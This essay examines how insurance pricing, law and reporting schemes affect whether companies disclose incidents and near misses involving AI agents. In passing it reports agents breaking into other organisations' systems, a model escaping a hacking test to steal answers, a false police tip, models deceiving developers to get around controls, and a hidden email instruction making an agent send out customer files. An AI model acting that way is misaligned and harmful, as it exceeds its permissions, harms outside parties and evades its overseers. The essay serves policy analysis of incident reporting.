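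Car insurers have long faced a version of this problem, because drivers often pay for small repairs themselves to keep a no-claims discount. Enzi and Thonhauser (2026), in *To report or not to report*, call this the "hunger for bonuses". Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium*, model drivers who report a loss only if it exceeds a threshold, and show that the best threshold equals the extra future cost a report would bring. If a report would add $3,000 to future premiums, the driver claims for a $4,000 dent but not for a $2,000 one. A company that followed this rule would never report a near miss, because there is no loss for the insurer to pay.

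### What an insurer can infer from silence

Perhaps the insurer should assume the worst about any company that reports no near misses. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies like this one, and 100 of them know of a near miss. A fair premium would be $500,000 for each of those 100 and about $167,000 for each of the other 900. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges every company the average, $200,000.

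In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why this kind of silence should not last. Suppose every company can cheaply prove what is in its record. The 900 companies with clean records would do so and save $33,000 each. The insurer would then know that the remaining 100 had near misses and charge them $500,000 each. If some near misses were worse than others, the companies with the mildest ones would disclose them next, and so on until only the companies with the worst stayed silent.

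The accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this argument fails when outsiders don't know whether there was anything to disclose. A company can show its insurer a report of a near miss, but it can hardly prove that nothing happened. The 900 companies with clean records therefore can't distinguish themselves from the 100, and everyone pays $200,000. Silence raises a company's premium by only $33,000, and the companies with clean records pay most of the total increase.

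Dye's argument probably describes AI agents better, because a company that never checked what its agents were doing may truthfully have nothing to report. Activity logs would help, but only if the insurer could be sure they were complete.

Honest reporting can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two companies each have ten near misses a year involving their agents. One company's monitoring catches eight, and the other's catches one. If both report everything they know, and the insurer charges by the number of reports, the company with the better monitoring pays more.

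### Application forms and duties to notify

The law gives companies some reasons to be honest. Insurers ask questions before they sell or renew a policy. If a false answer affected the insurer's decision, the insurer can often have the policy *rescinded*, which means the law treats it as if it had never existed.

In April 2022 the insurer Travelers sold a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. Travelers required ICS's chief executive to sign a separate form about multi-factor authentication, according to JD Supra (2022). A ransomware attack hit ICS in May. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had said it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access but actually used it only to protect its firewall.

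Travelers sued on 6 July to void the policy. Seven weeks later ICS agreed to a judgment rescinding it, as Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* explains. The two sides also agreed that ICS would get no cover for the attack, according to Law360's *Travelers Property Casualty Company of America v. International Control Services Inc* (2022).

Because ICS gave in, no court decided whether Travelers' allegations were true. The dispute was also about a safeguard, not a hidden incident. ICS had told Travelers about an earlier ransomware attack, from December 2020, and said it had since improved its security, and Travelers still sold it the policy. So a company that discloses an attack can still get insurance, though the disclosure may have raised the price ICS paid.

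Rescission is a harsher penalty than losing one claim, since it also removes cover for every other claim under the policy. But it matters mainly to companies that have a claim, so the threat of rescission may not outweigh a $300,000 increase. Requiring a signature may deter concealment better, because many executives who would leave a near miss unmentioned would hesitate to sign a statement that it never happened.

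Application forms can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because companies often have to disclose only the ones they know about. Suppose a review of an agent's logs costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of uncovering a near miss that the company would have to disclose, which would raise its premium by $300,000. The expected increase in premium is $30,000, so the review's total expected cost is $50,000. A company that skips the review avoids this cost and can still truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

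British law partly deals with this. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a company must disclose what it knows and what it ought to know, including anything a reasonable search would have revealed. If it fails to disclose something by honest mistake, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion to the premium it missed. An insurer that charged $200,000 but would have charged $500,000 had it known could pay $2 million of a $5 million claim. If the company hid the near miss deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse to pay anything. A company that carelessly failed to investigate is therefore still better off than one that investigated and lied about what it found.

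Many policies also require customers to report incidents during the year. British car insurers can require drivers to report every incident, even if they don't want to claim. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fault claims and no-claims bonuses*, insurers may cancel the policy or refuse a later claim if the driver doesn't report an incident. When a driver reports an accident but pays for the damage themselves, the insurer should record it as "notification only" and not reduce the no-claims discount.

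Business policies may require less reporting. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, note that standard American general liability policies typically require notice of an accident only when it may lead to a claim. The logistics company could argue that its near miss harmed nobody and so fell outside that duty. Where a duty does apply, it often begins when the company becomes aware of the incident, which gives managers a reason not to look too closely at an ambiguous alert.

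### Investigations without written reports

After a cyberattack, American companies routinely hire a law firm, often one their insurer has approved, to run the response. The law firm then hires the technical investigators. One purpose is to make the findings *privileged*, so that people who sue the company can't demand to see them.

Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022 to study how this affects investigations. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to avoid reports. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

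Several lawyers said they were less likely to want a report if the company's security had been very poor, even though other companies could learn the most from those reports. Some also kept recommendations out of writing, because if a client followed only three of nine and then suffered another attack, the written list could become evidence against the client.

Insurers almost never received written findings. Lawyers usually briefed them by phone and answered only factual questions. A broker recalled lawyers showing insurers slides but not letting them take photographs. One underwriter had rebuilt a ransomware pricing model after heavy losses in 2020 but had to work from personal understanding, "not from real data".

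This secrecy came mostly from lawyers' concern about lawsuits, particularly after courts ordered companies to hand over reports that their lawyers had considered privileged. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of cases had produced a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and at most a quarter did afterwards. Only some lawyers mentioned that an insurer might use the findings to refuse a claim or raise the premium.

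Insurers mostly accepted the arrangement because they would have to pay for many of those lawsuits. They also worried that demanding more would drive customers away. Because insurance pays for lawyers whose job is partly to limit the written record, it contributes to the secrecy even when nobody is thinking about next year's premium. Trout notes that critics of using insurers as safety regulators have cited cases in which insurers encouraged customers to hide information.

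Insurers can get more information if they insist. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' report, and the client handed it over. Another insurer tried talking to customers after paying their claims, when they had less to fear. They often still said little, even though the insurer sometimes declined to renew their policies as a result.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common these practices are. The interviews also mostly concern attacks that insurers knew about, because the victims had filed claims, but the insurers lacked a reliable account of the cause. This gap could be serious for AI agents, because without knowing the cause, an insurer couldn't tell one company's mistake from a flaw in a widely used model.

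### Injuries at work

Workers' compensation gives employers a similar incentive, because many schemes, including British Columbia's, charge an employer more if its workers claim more.

IWH (2021), a Canadian research institute, reports a survey of 699 people in British Columbia who said they had suffered a work-related injury or illness in the past three years. Of those who lost at least two days of work, 54% did not claim compensation. This is not strong evidence of concealment, because only 14% of those who did not claim mentioned fear of getting into trouble or pressure from employers or colleagues. About 40% did not know that they could claim or how to do it, and 36% thought it was not worth the trouble, often because they received sick pay instead.

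IWH estimates that employers discouraged claims in 3.7% to 13% of cases and considers the lower end more likely. Workers reported bonuses for accident-free work at 41% of the employers that had discouraged claims, compared with 6% of the others. A company that paid its engineers a bonus for a year without agent incidents might similarly discourage them from reporting incidents, even if its insurer never raised a premium.

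The survey didn't compare employers with and without claims-based premiums, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from experience rating. American data suggest that other causes matter a lot. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* cites a study that matched injury records in six states. Workers' compensation systems had missed over 180,000 injuries that caused lost work time, but the federal government's statistics had missed almost 340,000. Employers' premiums don't depend on what they report to government statisticians, so fear of higher premiums can't explain that gap.

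### Accidents that drivers kept quiet

Research on car insurance offers more direct evidence of how premiums affect reporting. The most direct comes from a Dutch insurer that let drivers withdraw a claim within six months and keep their discount. *Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008) found that drivers withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 claims for at-fault accidents, or about 7%. They did so most often in the middle of the discount scale, where a claim raised the premium most. The data can't show how many accidents drivers never reported, although their contracts required them to report every insured loss.

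*Ex Post Moral Hazard in Automobile Insurance Markets with Experience Rating* (Gong, 2017) used records of 5,000 Chinese cars from 2007 to 2013 to model drivers' decisions. It estimated that drivers hid about 24% of accidents, and that those with the best discount hid about 40%. Drivers with the best discount hid more because a claim raised their premiums more. They paid 70% of the base premium, but after one claim they paid 100%, 90% and 80% over the next three years, so the claim added 60% of a year's base premium in total. For a driver with no discount, a claim added only 30%.

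The hidden accidents made up only about 5% of total losses, because drivers hid the cheap ones. A car insurer can tolerate that, but it would be a bigger problem for an insurer of AI agents, because a cheap incident or a near miss may be the first sign that agents can do something dangerous. The insurer could miss that sign even if its customers reported 95% of their losses by value.

Li and Zheng (2024), in *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, show that higher penalties can make drivers both safer and more secretive. A Chinese reform, introduced region by region, raised the extra premium after one claim from 10% to 15%. Li and Zheng used over 7 million policies to compare regions with and without the reform. Claims for harm to other people fell by 28%. Drivers can't easily hide such accidents, so the drop probably reflects safer driving.

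Claims for damage to the driver's own car fell by 52%, and Li and Zheng attribute about 46% of that fall to drivers who had an accident but did not claim. Accidents of this kind therefore fell by about 28%, but an insurer that looked only at its claims would think they had halved. An AI insurer could easily make the same mistake if it raised its penalties and then saw fewer reported incidents.

Other studies give mixed results. *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts* (Robinson and Zheng, 2010) studied the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Alberta and, by Gong's account, attributes 25–45% of the decline in reported accidents between 1990 and 2005 to hiding. But *Het effect van de bonus/malus-regeling op schademeldingen* (Bijleveld, 1998) compared Dutch drivers with and without a no-claims discount and found that the discount did not generally reduce claims. Claims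 should have fallen if the discount made drivers either safer or more likely to hide accidents. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, a problem that Li and Zheng's comparison of regions before and after a reform deals with better.

The closest evidence on near misses is a survey about accidents too small for a claim. In LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *58% of motorists risk insurance cover by concealing minor accidents* (2019), 58% of 1,500 British motorists said they would not tell their insurer about a minor accident if the repair cost less than their deductible, even though most policies require them to. 60% thought a report would raise their premium. The survey covers only what people say they would do, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions sells data to insurers. But the results suggest that a duty to report has little effect when people expect reporting to cost them money.

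Companies have a harder time hiding incidents than drivers do, at least when the incident affects outsiders. Only one person may know about a scratched bumper, while a break-in by an AI agent may involve several engineers, a software supplier and a victim with its own records.

### Hidden from whom?

A company can tell one audience about an incident and keep it from another:

| Who doesn't know | What the company may hope to avoid | What encourages it to tell them |
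|---|---|---|
| The insurer | A higher premium, an exclusion or a refusal to renew | Application questions, duties to notify and the wish to get a claim paid |
| A regulator | An investigation or a fine | Reporting laws and the wish to stay on good terms |
| The public | Lawsuits and lost customers | The risk that a victim or researcher will reveal it first |

The lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed responded differently to different regulators. One always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission because a bad relationship with it would hurt the client in other matters. Many thought it wasn't worth complying with the Federal Trade Commission because it either had too few staff to prosecute or was likely to punish a company however much it cooperated.

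Concealing an incident also differs from failing to detect it. Telling them apart requires knowing when the incident happened, when someone at the company understood it, and when the company told others. Only a delay between understanding and telling can be concealment, and even that may be innocent, for example if the company needed to check the facts.

By this test, the agent incidents of 2026 mostly show failures to detect. OpenAI missed the May probing of Hugging Face at the time and took about a week to trace the July break-in to its agents, but disclosed the break-in within a day of doing so. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI has said that "some early signals" should have triggered an earlier response, which is an admission of poor judgement or monitoring rather than of concealment.

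Some of OpenAI's public disclosures came late or were incomplete. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly. In the RubyGems case, its staff apparently didn't know about the incident until then, so they had nothing to conceal. In the other cases, it isn't clear what the company knew beforehand. OpenAI says it is "committed to transparency". Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne wants AI developers to release more data whenever their agents affect other people's systems, which would make it easier to establish what a company knew.

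Anthropic's two-month delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police is hard to interpret for the same reason. It includes both the time to detect the tip and the time to report it, so the delay alone doesn't show a motive.

Dye's argument may help explain why Anthropic disclosed its incidents soon after OpenAI did. Once OpenAI had revealed its incident, outsiders could assume that every major developer had checked its logs, so silence from Anthropic would look more suspicious. But Anthropic may simply have thought that disclosure was the right thing to do.

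None of these incidents shows a company hiding anything from an insurer, but an incident that a company hid successfully would not be in the record. There also seems to be no public account of what the developers told their insurers. Insurance was probably a minor consideration for them. At the rates that insurers quoted to Trout for catastrophe cover, OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year. Lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers could cost OpenAI far more than a higher premium. An ordinary company that deploys agents might give the premium more weight, but incidents at such companies rarely become public.

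### Claims have to be reported to be paid

Insurance can also encourage companies to report incidents, because an insured company must report a loss to be paid for it. An uninsured company has no insurer to tell, and it still has to worry about lawsuits and its reputation. Suppose an agent's mistake costs the logistics company $2 million, its deductible is $50,000, and a claim would raise its premium by $300,000 a year for three years. If it claims, it receives $1.95 million and pays $900,000 more in premiums, which leaves it $1.05 million better off than if it hadn't.

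This fits the evidence from car insurance, where drivers hid many small accidents but claimed for about 95% of losses by value. Claims-made policies give firms another reason to report, because early notice can keep a later claim under the old policy's terms. When firms do report, an insurer with many customers can notice a pattern that no single customer could see.

The prospect of payment encourages companies to report incidents only if they know they have cover. In British Columbia, more injured workers failed to claim because they didn't know about the scheme than because they were pressured not to. Silent cover for AI agents may go unclaimed for the same reason. Insurers pay nothing for a near miss, so a company gains nothing by reporting one unless the insurer offers something else in return.

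The new AI exclusions could also lead companies to report a loss but hide the agent's part in it. In the forklift case, an insurer that excludes generative AI may pay nothing if the warehouse blames its agent, but may pay in full and record an ordinary forklift accident if the warehouse blames the employee who was supposed to supervise the agent. IWH found a similar problem in British Columbia, where 4–12% of the claims that employers and workers filed as involving no lost work time may have involved some. Such misreporting would make it even harder for insurers that excluded AI for lack of data to collect that data.

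## How could insurance reward the disclosure of incidents?

The logistics company hid its near miss because telling the insurer would have cost $300,000, while staying silent cost about $50,000 on average. Insurers and lawmakers can change both amounts. But a company may also stay silent because it fears a lawsuit, or have nothing to report because it never checked its agent's logs. A promise about premiums does little to solve either problem.

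### Terms an insurer could offer

Many claims-made policies already reward early notification through a clause often called *notice of circumstances*. The company tells the insurer about an incident that might lead to a claim, including what happened, when, and who might sue. If someone later sues, the insurer treats the claim as if it had arrived on the date of the notice, so the policy in force on that date covers it.

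Suppose the logistics company sees a 5% chance that its client will sue for $2 million after renewal. If the company gives notice now, its current policy should cover the lawsuit even though it will have expired by then. Without notice, the company would have to rely on its next policy, which will probably exclude claims from incidents it already knew about. Notice is therefore worth about $100,000, which brings the total benefit of disclosure to $150,000, still only half of the $300,000 premium increase.

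The clause also requires a specific incident. Insurers tend to reject vague notices, because otherwise every company would send one before each renewal. A company that has only read that its agent's model can break out of its confines probably can't use the clause to keep its old terms.

A cap on premium increases could make up the difference. If the insurer promised to raise the premium by no more than $100,000 after a voluntary report, the company would be $50,000 better off disclosing. American car insurers sell something similar called "accident forgiveness", where a driver's first accident does not raise the premium.

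Companies without near misses would have to pay for the cap. In the earlier group of 1,000 companies, the 100 with near misses would each pay $300,000 for cover that should cost $500,000. The other 900 would each pay about $189,000, which is less than the $200,000 they pay when everyone stays silent but more than the $167,000 their own risk justifies. A rival could offer cover for $180,000 to any company that signs a statement saying it has had no near misses, leaving the first insurer with the expensive customers. The insurer would also have to promise to renew, since a cap doesn't help a company that loses its cover. Insurers could more easily keep both the cap and the promise to renew if most of them offered both.

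Neither term helps if the company never reviews the agent's logs. The review had an expected cost of $50,000, including the 10% chance of a $300,000 premium increase. The cap lowers that expected cost to $30,000, so a premium credit of the same amount for doing the review would cover it.

Insurers should give the credit for doing the review, whatever it finds. That way, a company with good monitoring doesn't pay more for noticing its mistakes, and nobody gains by sending in trivial reports. An outside firm would probably have to hold the logs, or a company could collect the credit and withhold its findings.

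None of these terms protects the company if its own report is used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. Trout notes that lawyers provided by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder. An insurer that offered a credit for investigations but provided such lawyers would be paying them to withhold the findings that the credit was meant to produce.

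### How pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

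The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It failed because pilots did not trust the agency that could punish them. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how the FAA then brought in NASA, the space agency, as an "honest broker" with no power over pilots' licences. The new system began in April 1976.

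A pilot who makes a mistake fills in a form with a detachable strip for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. They stamp the strip with the date and send it back without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* adds that they destroy the original report once the anonymous version is in the database, so only the pilot can then prove who filed it.

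The strip is useful because the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report their own violations. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for the waiver: the violation was accidental; it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence; the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years; and the person reported it within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation using evidence from elsewhere, but it can't use the report unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

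People in aviation use the system. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Part of the growth comes from airlines, which can now forward copies of reports made to their own programmes. NASA has also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for one in use.

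It is harder to show that the system prevents accidents. NASA says it contributed to several safety rules, but that the number of accidents it prevented is unknowable. Flying also became safer for many other reasons.

A dispute in 1979 gives some idea of how much protection reporters need. At first, one report shielded everyone involved in an incident. The head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, complained that this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the agency completed 324. A congressman replied that the FAA's own procedures or equipment were to blame in about two-thirds of the blocked cases. In the end the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who reports, and excluded anyone with a recent violation. Pilots' groups had warned that reports would stop if the FAA removed the waiver. Reports grew about twentyfold under the narrower waiver, so limited protection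 seems to be enough if people trust it.

The FAA makes a similar offer to companies. According to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023), it forgoes civil penalties when a company detects a violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause. An insurer could also make a premium cap conditional on fixing the cause, so a company that reported a near miss and then did nothing about it would lose the cap.

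Reports like these are a poor basis for calculating a premium. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that the agency does not verify them. Nobody knows what share of incidents people report, so if reports double, there may be twice as many incidents or just more willingness to report them. ACSF (2026), an air charter safety group, says its voluntary reports show where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much the risk has changed.

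An insurer of AI agents could learn a lot from incident reports. A single believable report can reveal a danger that underwriters had never considered, even if it isn't enough to estimate how often that danger will occur.

### A database at NIST

CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, to run an AI incident database. Companies could voluntarily report routine incidents in return for confidentiality and a "safe harbor" from punishment, but they would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS thinks NIST could start voluntary reporting without a new law, but that mandatory reporting would probably need an act of Congress.

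Incident reporting has broad support. In July 2026, 37 authors from AIUC, Aon, QBE, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations proposed a voluntary incident database at NIST. Schwarcz and Wolff favour compulsory reporting.

The voluntary track would offer companies less protection than NASA offers pilots. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it is the agency that would impose the penalty. NIST doesn't fine AI companies, and it can't stop a state attorney general from investigating or a victim from suing. CSIS says legislation could protect reports from lawsuits and public records requests, but it is discussing the mandatory track. Without a law that protects voluntary reports, a cautious lawyer would probably advise a client not to file one.

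The insurance application is another obstacle. If the logistics company sends NIST an anonymous report and then tells its insurer that it knows of no incidents, the report is proof that it lied. Insurers would have to agree not to ask about incidents that a company had reported to the database, or at least not to raise the premium because of them.

CSIS also argues that companies can share AI incidents more freely than cyber incidents, because a report that an AI system invented a medical code gives attackers nothing to use. That is true of many mistakes, but if a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent send out customer files, a detailed report would show criminals how to repeat the attack. The database would have to hold back such reports until the developer had fixed the flaw.

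NIST could probably hide which retailer's agent issued a wrong refund, because thousands of companies use AI agents. It would have much more trouble hiding the identity of the developers of the most advanced models. If a report describes a model that escaped from a hacking test and broke into another company to steal the answers, readers will know within minutes that the developer is OpenAI. Even a vaguer report might leave only five plausible developers.

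NIST could remove more detail. NASA's system dropped the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft before pilots' groups would support it. But an insurer most needs the name of the AI model, because it shows which other customers might have the same problem. As a compromise, NIST could keep the name secret and tell each insurer only how many of its policyholders use the affected model. The insurer could then judge its accumulation risk without being told who had reported the incident, although it could often guess who had because three developers supply most of the market.

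### Laws that require reports

Several governments already require AI developers to report serious incidents. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Law | Who must report | How quickly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
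| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Signed in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on severity | Duty since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |

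MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The logistics company only uses someone else's model, so it has no duty under any of the three laws. The EU's rules for high-risk systems would also cover companies that use such systems, which must tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident.

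Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim could report one that the developer didn't. California's law also protects employees who report risks (Center Forward, 2026), which makes hiding an incident even riskier.

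The state laws define incidents narrowly. Most of New York's definition depends on death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, where a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and cost far less. California's law includes one kind of near miss, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

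A disclosure deadline would not have helped much in July. OpenAI disclosed the break-in within 72 hours of discovering it. The longer delay came before the discovery, and a legal deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make a company look for break-ins sooner.

Insurers have no right to see the reports. New York exempts the reports from its public records law and lets the state office share them only with other government bodies. From January 2028 the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. If there are only three incidents a year, the summary may contain very little that an underwriter can use. The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That department also regulates insurers, so it could warn them in general terms about a new danger.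 Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing the confidential reports with other states, but insurers would still not see them.

New York's reporting rules don't stop a developer from giving its insurer a copy of its incident reports, so an insurer could make that a condition of cover. Mandatory reports would also make lies easier to prove, because they create a dated record of what the company knew. That addresses part of the problem Dye describes, that outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose.

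The state laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration wants a federal law that overrides them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) explains. A bipartisan draft in Congress would suspend state rules on the development of AI models for three years and add federal incident reporting.

### Admitting errors to patients

Companies also stay silent because they expect that disclosing an incident will bring a lawsuit. Hospitals have the same fear, but in 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting its mistakes to patients, which many lawyers advise against. When something goes wrong, the hospital investigates. If the care was poor, it tells the patient, apologises and offers compensation. If the care was reasonable, it explains why and defends itself in court if it has to.

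In a study published in 2010, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the health system's malpractice claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

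Claims fell by 36%, lawsuits by 65%, and the cost of liability by more than half. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan at the time, so it can't show that honesty caused the drop. But it is good evidence that honesty did not cause a large increase in lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues later studied similar programmes in Massachusetts and found improvements at some hospitals and no worsening of liability at any.

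The University of Michigan insures itself, so nobody else had to approve its apologies. An ordinary liability policy usually forbids the insured company to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent. A company could therefore lose its cover if it told a client about its agent's mistake and offered to pay for it. The insurer could cheaply let the company apologise and settle small claims without asking, for example up to the $50,000 deductible, which the company pays anyway.

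Unlike a patient who wakes up with the wrong knee bandaged, the victim of an AI agent may not know that anything went wrong. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed. An honest explanation may calm a patient who was about to sue, but telling a victim who was unaware of the harm can create a claim that would never have existed. The Michigan figures are therefore more encouraging for a botched order that a customer has already complained about than for a break-in that the victim has not noticed. One mistake by an agent can also affect thousands of people, which makes individual apologies and offers much harder to manage.

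### The conflict with prevention

A premium that ignores reported incidents makes companies more willing to report but gives them less reason to prevent incidents. Suppose the logistics company has a 20% chance of a near miss each year. Requiring an employee to approve every new system the agent enters would cut the chance to 10% but cost $20,000 a year. The policy has the early notification clause, so hiding a near miss costs the company $150,000 on average.

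| How the insurer responds to a near miss | What the company does | Cost of a near miss to the company | Yearly gain from the safeguard | Worth $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $300,000, and the company can hide it | Hides it | $150,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Adds $300,000, and the company can't hide it | Reports it | $300,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Adds at most $100,000 | Reports it | $100,000 | $10,000 | No |
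| Adds at most $100,000, and gives a $15,000 credit for the safeguard | Reports it | $100,000 | $25,000 | Yes |

The cap weakens the incentive to prevent near misses, but only from $15,000 to $10,000, because the company would have hidden them without the cap. A large increase is a strong incentive only when the company can't avoid it. The Chinese car insurance reform, which made drivers both safer and more secretive, fits this pattern.

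An insurer could therefore charge fully for claims from outsiders and for incidents it discovers itself, and apply the cap only to near misses that a company reports voluntarily. Requiring the company to fix problems promptly would stop it from reporting the same one every year at a discount.

The company receives the credit for the safeguard whether or not anything goes wrong, so the credit gives it no reason to hide incidents. The credit also rewards a careful company that was unlucky, which would be penalized if the insurer set premiums by the number of incidents. But the insurer has to check that employees approve each new system and know which safeguards reduce harm.

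Incident reports are the obvious way to find out which safeguards work. Suppose an insurer's 1,000 customers report 30 near misses in a year, and 24 of them involve agents that can log in to other companies' systems. If only 200 customers allow such logins, the rate of reported near misses is 12% among them and 0.75% among the rest. The insurer could raise the price for all 200, whether or not they had reported a near miss, and lower it for any company that removes the access. A company that reported would then pay no more than a company with the same set-up that didn't.

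This would slightly undercharge a company whose own staff were the problem, which seems acceptable in return for the information. Forgiveness also depends on the insurer having many similar customers. If only five companies build the most advanced models and one of them reports a break-out, the insurer can't spread the increase over 200 others, and the company that reported will pay most of it. Forgiveness is therefore better suited to the many companies that use agents, while compulsory reporting is better suited to the few that build the models.
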